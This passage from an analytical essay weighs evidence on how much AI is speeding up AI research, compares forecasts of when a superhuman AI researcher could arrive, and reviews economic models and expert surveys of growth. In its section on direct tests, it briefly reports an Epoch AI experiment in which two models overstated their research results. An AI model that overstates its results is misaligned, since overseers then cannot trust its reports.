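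### Are researchers ten times faster?

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure matches reports from Anthropic's staff, who in October put their own uplift at about twelvefold. Staff gave their estimates by emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

People are bad at judging their own speed. In an early-2025 experiment, METR found that software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Anthropic's staff have far better tools and more practice than those developers had, but doing old tasks faster is also not the same as producing more value. Participants in a broader survey by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of 3x but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work.

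Code output gives a more objective figure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers once spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the labour uplift is √8, or 2.8. Thomas Kwa, who did the calculation at METR, settled on about 2.5. The figure could be too high, because AI may write longer code for the same job and people now write small programs they would not have bothered with before. It could also be too low, because AI helps with other work and has improved since.

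Tadepalli tests the large uplift figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If Anthropic's uplift were sevenfold, it should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question and published the results in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2.

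With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiments, losing 30 percent of compute multiplies research output by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85. A labour uplift of 1.34 would make up for the loss. Tadepalli concludes that the true uplift is much closer to 1.34 than to 7. But the question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the answer leaves out the uplift from GPT-5.2 itself. If GPT-5.2 doubled researchers' speed, for example, the total uplift would be about 2.7, close to Kwa's figure for Anthropic.

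### Six methods and their dates

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which put events five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. In August, the group's earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, the whole group thought one would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

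| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's small model of the feedback loop | sometime in 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
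| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The research taste method estimates when AI's research taste will reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher if it keeps improving at the recent pace. This gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The estimate doesn't require progress to accelerate further. It also depends less than the other methods' estimates on why progress sped up, so nostalgebraist's objection would only partly undermine it. However, it requires an estimate of AI's current research taste, which is hard to measure.

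The forecasters estimate how much each extra point on the capability index multiplies AI's contribution to software research. That factor must have been rising, and they extend the rise in a straight line. Suppose each point used to multiply the contribution by 1.05 and now multiplies it by 1.10. Ten extra points would once have multiplied the contribution by 1.6. They now multiply it by 2.6, and will multiply it by 4 if the factor reaches 1.15. So even a steady rise in the factor makes the contribution grow faster and faster. The method gives December 2027 if staff reports of labour uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago.

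Davidson's small model assumes that software progress can keep accelerating without more chips. On that assumption, it predicts superintelligence in about a year, so the Superhuman AI Researcher has to come earlier, sometime in 2027. The forecast gives no date if the assumption is wrong.

Anthropic has also published a graph of the share of its research tasks that AI can do at various levels of independence. Extending these trends gives a date of late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, did a similar exercise and expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. Like Kwa's eight-parameter model, both projections assume that AI will automate the last tasks as smoothly as the earlier ones.

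The latest date comes from assuming that the labour uplift reported by staff will keep growing exponentially. It could be too late because it leaves out any extra speed from automation, or too early because staff may be overstating their uplift. The effect of overstatement depends on whether it changes over time. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output in a March survey and a 12-fold uplift in the October polls. If the two are comparable, uplift doubles every 4.4 months. If staff reported twice the true figure both times, the growth rate would be the same and the date would be only 4.4 months later. If they did so only in October, the true doubling time would be 12 months and the date would be years later.

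All but one of the methods give a date in 2027, but most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it, so several of the dates will be too early if AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.7. OpenAI's plans are separate evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision, so the target may be easier to reach than replacing the best human team. OpenAI also expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of research activity.

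### Filtering a model that was surprised

February 2027, the earliest date, comes from the AI Futures Model itself. Each run of the model draws a value for every uncertain input and simulates one possible future. To match a new observation, the forecasters kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026, then looked at the dates in those runs. In the median case among them, AI's research taste had already matched a median human researcher's by September. The runs give an earlier date than the straight line for research taste because automation also speeds up progress further in the runs.

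In many of the runs that match the November figure, AI's contribution rises very steeply. The forecasters therefore tried keeping only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. AI's contribution rises more slowly in these runs, and they give later dates.

Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if one of the runs describes the world fairly well. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 percent of the model's runs reached a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The runs that pass the filter have unusual combinations of inputs from the edges of the forecasters' guesses, where the guesses are least reliable.

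If a model gave the observed result only a 4 percent chance, the result is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90 percent confident in the model and gave 10 percent to the possibility that something else was going on, which would have given the result a 50 percent chance. The model now has a weight of 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.036, and the alternative has 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the forecaster should now give the alternative 58 percent. Filtering the model's runs can't make this correction, because it compares them only with one another.

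Alternatively, METR's estimate could be too high, extra experiments could have caused much of the speed-up, or AI could help research in a way the equations leave out. Only the last explanation clearly supports an earlier date. Lifland and colleagues looked for changes to the model's inputs and structure that would explain the mismatch, but reached no strong conclusions. Until they find an explanation, the February date deserves less weight than the dates later in 2027. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this could change soon. METR's finding is hard to reconcile with runs in which AI has already had a typical researcher's judgment for months.

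Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The report is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

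Davidson also points out that if AI did not cause the faster progress, and neither hiring nor experiments grew unusually fast, then the same research effort must now be producing more progress than before. That would make a later feedback loop stronger.

### Evidence from other laboratories and tests

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The laboratory's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

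A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report unless a lot changed in a few weeks. Both could also be right if AI is contributing a great deal but only making up for ideas getting harder to find, so that the index rises no faster than before. The October report is better evidence about pace because it includes a measurement.

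Tadepalli takes Google DeepMind's recent success as evidence that better internal models are not the main source of AI progress. DeepMind's public models largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn, after being well behind six months earlier. If better internal models were the main source of progress, the laboratory with the weaker ones should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because extra compute can also close a gap, and the leaders may have better models they haven't released.

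In direct tests, AI has struggled to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

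These are only three research problems, and the strongest internal models may do better. The results are also compatible with a large labour uplift, because an AI that runs every experiment competently can save a researcher most of the week even if it would choose the wrong experiments by itself. They are much stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in early 2027, which would have to choose experiments better than the best people do. METR's figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they can't show how quickly AI is getting better at choosing experiments.

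### From automated research to the economy

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a milestone inside AI companies, so its date is not the date of the second phase. The AI Futures Project separately forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Its forecasters put the chance of this arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

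That forecast assumes that an AI superhuman at AI research will soon make AI that is superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence on this step. AI researchers can run experiments on their own chips, but learning to manage a hospital or negotiate a contract may require data that exists only outside the lab. Collecting that data could take a long time, however good the researchers are.

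Faster AI research shortens only the part of the wait for economic transformation that depends on research. Suppose that without any speedup, AI capable of transforming the economy would be four years away, and firms would then need five years to build the equipment and reorganise their work. If AI progress were twice as fast, the capable AI would arrive in two years and the economic change in seven instead of nine, unless the better AI also helped firms build and reorganise faster.

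## How long after capable AI would the economy change?

The five years that firms took to build and reorganise in that example were an assumption, and economists disagree widely about the real figure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Many of these forecasters accept the same basic theory of growth but differ over how much work machines will take over, how quickly, and whether the remaining work will limit growth.

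### Growth once machines do the work

In the standard model, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* (machines, buildings and chips) and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* *K*^*a* *L*^(1−*a*)

The exponent *a* is about 0.4. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only 32 percent, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Eventually all investment goes to replacing old equipment, and further growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

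Now suppose machines can do all the work. Labour drops out of the equation, and output is simply *BK*, where *B* is what each dollar of capital produces in a year. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a share *δ* of capital wears out each year, then

growth = *sB* − *δ*

Doubling the number of machines now doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines, so growth no longer slows. The table assumes that 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

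| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if owners reinvest 25% | Growth if owners reinvest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 2% | 9% |
| $0.50 | 7.5% | 20% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 45% |

The first row uses roughly today's ratio of output to capital, as estimated by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. At that ratio, full automation would leave growth at 2 percent if a quarter of output were reinvested. For growth to explode, the machines that replace workers must also be cheap relative to what they produce, or their owners must reinvest far more than people do now.

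Better technology can also raise *B*. If half of output goes back into machines and *B* starts at $0.50 and rises by 10 percent a year, growth climbs from 20 percent to 35 percent after five years and 60 percent after ten. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) expect something like this, because a larger AI workforce would produce more ideas as well as more goods. They also expect a burst of growth from the automation itself if it happens quickly.

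The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* accepts such models as useful thought experiments but objects that growth from investment must eventually fade if labour keeps any role at all. That is true, but the fading may take a very long time. If labour's exponent is 0.05 instead of zero and growth starts at 20 percent, growth is still about 13 percent after capital has grown a thousandfold. The objection is much stronger if the remaining human work is essential.

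### What if some tasks stay slow?

Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* to explain "weak links", the slow tasks that limit what people gain from fast ones.

Suppose AI can supply a fraction *f* of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, and the amount of all other work stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

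(1 − *f*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When *σ* is low, the scarcest kind of work limits output, just as a shortage of eggs limits a bakery that has unlimited flour.

| Share of work AI supplies without limit | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times today's output | 2 times | 16 times |
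| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but output rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure when *σ* is 0.2. If everything that AI freed could move into the other half of the economy, output would rise to 2.4 times its original level, but few lawyers can quickly retrain as electricians.

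These are changes in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A 2.4-fold rise means growth of 19 percent a year if it takes five years and 3 percent a year if it takes thirty. Jones expects such changes to take a few decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated the process with a model fitted to past automation. In a preliminary version from January, output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060. That adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth up to 2040, too little to count as a second phase by any of the usual thresholds.

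People who expect fast growth mostly accept this model's logic but reject its inputs. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model's building blocks would have been familiar ten years ago and that it is unlikely to change optimists' minds. Jones lists tasks he thinks will stay human for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient through the night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that Jones's own model would then produce rapid growth. This prediction rests largely on METR's time horizons, which cover software and similar work. It needs separate evidence about robots, because a system that can finish a month-long programming project may still be unable to pull a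 cable through a wall.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that projects the path of the whole economy from assumptions about AI. In its central loop, investors pay for computing power, developers use it to train and run better AI, the AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Investors choose how much to spend, but adding computing power very quickly costs them more. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, considers this link between AI development, automation and investment its main contribution.

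In GATE, growth speeds up long before AI can do every task. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and growth passes 30 percent a year somewhere between 50 and 70 percent automation. Epoch AI was surprised that such large effects came so early.

GATE's growth rates are so high partly because its AI takes over tasks so fast. By the formula for weak links, with a *σ* of 0.5 and all the freed workers and equipment moving to other tasks, automating 30 percent of work roughly doubles output. The economy grows by about 20 percent a year if that takes four years, but by less than 4 percent a year if it takes twenty.

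Its dates therefore depend on how much effective compute it takes to automate each further share of tasks, the same unknown threshold that makes forecasts based on computing power uncertain. They also depend on *σ* and on the extra cost of building quickly. Epoch AI considers the default timing too aggressive. The relation between automation and growth is more useful than the dates, since a forecaster can combine it with a later date for automation.

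Growth can still be fast when automation is slower. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI reaches full automation within 20 years. In the model, growth rises to about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. Growth takes off once machines have replaced enough labour that workers are no longer scarce, so the economy could look fairly ordinary for much of the 20 years.

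### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and Jones also worked with three Anthropic researchers on scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, which makes up about 62 percent of employment, and output would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
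| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
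| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For small changes, the model's direct productivity gain is the share of work done with AI, times the logarithmic gain on that work, times labour's share of income. In the substantial scenario, these are 12 percent, 0.45 (equivalent to a 57 percent gain) and 60 percent, which gives about 3 percent. Output rises by more, 8 percent, because automation also makes capital more profitable, so investors build 14 percent more of it.

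All three scenarios start from Korinek and colleagues' estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, the share of work that uses AI must grow by a factor of 2.4 every year to reach 30 percent by 2030. The yearly factor is 1.85 in the substantial scenario and 1.35 in the modest one. The 13-point difference in growth between the modest and extreme scenarios thus comes from different assumptions about three and a half years of progress and adoption, and different guesses about how much AI helps.

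Growth of 15 percent in 2030 also might not last until 2035. At the start of 2030, AI in the extreme scenario already does almost half of all cognitive work, so within a few years it would run short of cognitive work to take over. Robots or much faster innovation would have to keep growth high after that. The absence of robots is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

### Do five things have to go right?

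Moll and Imas agree that growth could explode in theory, and show that an ordinary textbook model produces an explosion with seemingly reasonable numbers. But they think double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require five conditions to hold at once. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. The conditions are not independent, though, because very capable AI would make several of them more likely. Some may also be unnecessary.

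They support their 4 to 5 percent baseline by asking how much richer people expect to be in 15 years. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich, which sounds like a great deal, and growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, the economy would have to grow by about 6 percent a year for the next ten to double within the 15 years.

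This is a good way to notice how extreme some forecasts are, though it relies on intuitions from ordinary times. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu observes that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Their growth shows that an economy can build and reorganise that fast when it can copy existing machines and methods, but it doesn't show that the leading economies can invent new ones that fast.

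Moll and Imas's first condition is fast automation across the whole economy. Speed seems essential, but the automation may not need to be economy-wide. Growth reaches double digits in both GATE and Anthropic's extreme scenario when AI does about 30 percent of the work. In Anthropic's model, AI does no physical work.

Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. When a product becomes cheap, its share of spending often shrinks, as happened with food. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, concludes that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. If people spend half their money on automated goods, the economy grows by 16 percent, but if they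 spend only a tenth, it grows by less than 5 percent. The best reply, from Bayesian Investor, is that AI will soon automate the remaining goods too. That reply is weaker for services that people value because a human provides them, such as live sport. If people ended up spending most of their income on such services, measured growth could stay low in a very rich society.

Firms also have to invest to produce the output, and somebody has to buy it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas traces the worry that demand will fall short to writers such as Martin Ford, who argued that workers who lose their wages can't buy what the machines make. The obvious answer is that the machines' owners receive the income. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. But the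 model behind this scenario leaves out the possibility that disruption reduces demand.

Owners may prefer to buy more machines instead of consumer goods. Those purchases still count as output, but Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, finds that innovators could lose their reason to continue, because the rewards for AI innovation come from a consumer market that shrinks relative to the economy. Investors don't seem to expect this soon, though they can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, calculate that current AI investment implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030, or 1 to 12 points a year over four years. That range covers both Moll and Imas's baseline and the forecasts they reject.

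Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks will not destroy much economic value. A single attack would have to be enormous to change the date by much. If it wiped out 5 percent of a year's output, an economy growing by 15 percent would lose about four months. Losing another 5 percent every year would cut growth to about 9 percent, and firms might respond by keeping AI away from their most important systems. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing three years before Moll and Imas, answered a different list of nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI. They concluded that none of these objections decisively rules out explosive growth, which is a weaker claim than saying that explosive growth is likely.

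The last condition is that AI automates research and so causes explosive technological progress. Anthropic's extreme scenario suggests that a few years of double-digit growth don't require this. In that scenario, output grows by 15.4 percent even though AI barely speeds up the discovery of new ideas, whose stock grows by 2.0 percent a year instead of 1.7. But this only partly answers the question, because Korinek and colleagues assume how fast AI itself improves, and that pace may depend on automated research.

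### When automated research would spread

The innovation effect is small in Anthropic's model because its research budget is a fixed share of output on top of a trend. If AI raises output by 32 percent, research spending also rises by about 32 percent, which at first raises the growth of ideas by roughly the same proportion, from 1.7 percent a year to about 2.2 percent. In the model, better ideas also don't improve AI's ability to automate work. Korinek and colleagues therefore consider their estimate a likely lower bound, and contrast it with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek in which automated research produces explosive growth.

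A simple extension of the research equation for AI software shows what such growth requires. In that equation, progress accelerates without more chips if *r*, the ratio *α*/*β*, is greater than 1. Now add a second field, such as the technology for making chips and machines. Better software makes each AI researcher more productive, and better manufacturing pays for more of them, so each field helps both. If AI does all the research, growth explodes when

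*r*₁ + *r*₂ > 1

Software and the wider economy could together produce an explosion even if neither could alone. Korinek and colleagues use a value equivalent to an *r* of 0.35 for ideas in the economy as a whole, which is far too low by itself. An *r* of 0.7 for software would also be too low, but the two add up to 1.05, which is just enough. With Forethought's central value of 1.2 for software, the sum is 1.55.

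If people still do part of the research, the condition becomes harder to meet. When AI does a fraction *f* of it, growth explodes if

*f*(*r*₁ + *r*₂) > 1

A sum of 1.55 requires AI to do at least 65 percent of the research in both fields, and a sum of 1.05 requires 95 percent. These percentages assume that AI can partly make up for slow human work. But if testing a drug requires observing patients for a year, for example, automating all the other laboratory work may not be enough.

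Like the condition for software alone, this one contains no dates, and the slower field could still take decades to speed up. If software improves every month and factories every few years, the software boom will come well before the industrial one.

### Electricity, computers and AI

Past technologies took a long time to affect productivity, even when people recognised their importance early. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found in a 1990 study that electric motors drove less than 5 percent of the machinery in American factories in 1899 and about half only around 1920. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, often in a new building.

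Computers were also slow to change the economy. Harford (2025) recounts in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that in the late 1960s they looked set to double economic growth, yet American growth slumped after 1970. Productivity growth didn't clearly pick up until the mid-1990s, and the improvement lasted only about a decade.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with three inventions to ask how long its effect could last. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, and then growth returned to normal. The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to further inventions in many industries, and the microscope did too because it improved research. An invention like the light bulb could still produce a decade of very fast growth if everyone adopted it at once, so the comparison is more about how long a second phase would last than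 when it would start.

Measurement adds another delay. An opinion column in the IMF magazine *Finance & Development* (2026) argues that GDP figures currently overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count the huge spending on equipment, and understate its wider effects because they miss productivity gains elsewhere. GDP figures missed the early benefits of computers in the same way. A second phase could therefore begin before the statistics show it, though growth of 15 percent would be hard to miss for long.

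Firms have adopted AI faster than they adopted electric motors, but most are still at an early stage. Korinek and colleagues use Census Bureau data showing that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* describes a broader survey in which most enterprises were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and about a third had begun to use it at scale. A firm counts as a user even if only one department tries AI on a few tasks, so these figures are higher than AI's share of all work, which Korinek and colleagues put at only 1.4 percent in mid-2026.

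The share of factory machinery that ran on electric motors grew by about 12 percent a year between 1899 and 1920. Even in Anthropic's modest scenario, AI's share of work grows by 35 percent a year. The comparison is slightly favorable to AI because small shares grow most easily, but it suggests that the modest scenario is not especially pessimistic by historical standards.

The curves behind the scenarios also imply that people will use AI on half of the work it can affect by mid-2029 in the extreme scenario, autumn 2030 in the substantial one and the end of 2035 in the modest one. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would still have to choose between these adoption paths.

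### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

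Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. If a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, an AI that discovers it instantly shortens the wait only from twelve years to eight. Kapoor and colleagues start their analysis there, then ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently, since the eight years are not fixed either.

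Their position is hard to turn into a date because, if institutions set the pace, the second phase depends on reforms that nobody has yet designed. But it weakens the case for predicting an earlier date whenever AI improves. In the drug example, further improvement in discovery would make no difference.

The main counter-argument is that AI could do much of the deployment work itself. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories they powered, a capable AI could study how a firm works, write the software that connects it to the firm's records, train the staff and correct its own mistakes. It could also take over a remote worker's job using the same email account and instructions, so the firm would have less to reorganise. If established firms were slow to adopt AI, new firms that used it from the start could take their customers. In Epoch AI's podcast conversation *AI in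 2040*, the speakers say that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected haven't appeared so far.

So far, though, AI has spread mostly through work that one person can hand to it without asking anyone else. Deployment is also a series of tasks, and the slowest ones limit how quickly it can be finished. Suppose a firm needs one year to connect its software, two to reorganise its staff and two to build new equipment. If AI speeds up the software work tenfold and the reorganisation twofold, the total falls from five years to about three. To get it below two years, AI would have to speed up the construction as well.

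How fast people and machines could build things is a separate question from how fast firms can reorganise. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates the maximum growth rate if AI and robots supplied all the labour and factories otherwise used today's methods, and allows several years of transition before growth reaches that rate. One reader doubted that the solar power in the estimate could supply reliable electricity with only four hours of battery storage, and another doubted that there was enough oil for an economy ten times as large. Better technology might solve both problems, but somebody would still have to build the new power plants before the factories could use them.

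## What dates do experts, forecasters and markets give?

Most economists who try to weigh these delays expect no second phase before 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected American output to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is close to the 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year forecast for 2026 to 2029 in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026).

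The respondents also forecast growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate scenario 47 percent and the rapid scenario 14 percent.

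The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth. It combines the two groups of AI experts, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their analysis.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

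The last column is the most surprising. By the late 2040s, AI that outperforms people at most work would have had at least 15 years to spread, yet the median economist expects only 3.5 percent growth. Slow adoption alone can't easily explain this, since even electric motors went from rare to driving half of American factory machinery in about 20 years. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study.

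The median forecasts come with a lot of uncertainty. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist sees a 10 percent chance that growth will exceed 7 percent a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert sees a 10 percent chance that it will exceed 9.3 percent. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

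### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent of the variance comes from individual uncertainty, because each economist considers a wide range of growth rates possible. Another 16.1 percent comes from economists expecting different growth under the same scenario for AI progress, and only 0.3 percent comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

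The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a less than 7 percent chance, and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent. But this disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts, because they expect similar growth in every scenario. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2020s are 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5 percent. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent raises that only to 2.6 percent.

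For someone who expects 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same doubling would raise the forecast from about 6 percent to 10 percent. So the finding applies to people who expect AI to have modest effects, and the sample included few people who expect large ones. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the most extreme views and that two people who chose "rapid" may have imagined different AI. The scenarios also describe only 2030, so the study doesn't measure how much economists disagree about whether such AI will arrive in 2035 or 2060.

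In April and May 2026, AI experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

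These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If you include the other 20 percent, the experts' chance of AGI reaches one half only around 2057. The same experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of agriculture. This can be consistent with growth forecasts of 2 or 3 percent, because the question was about importance to society, which need not show up as output.

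### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

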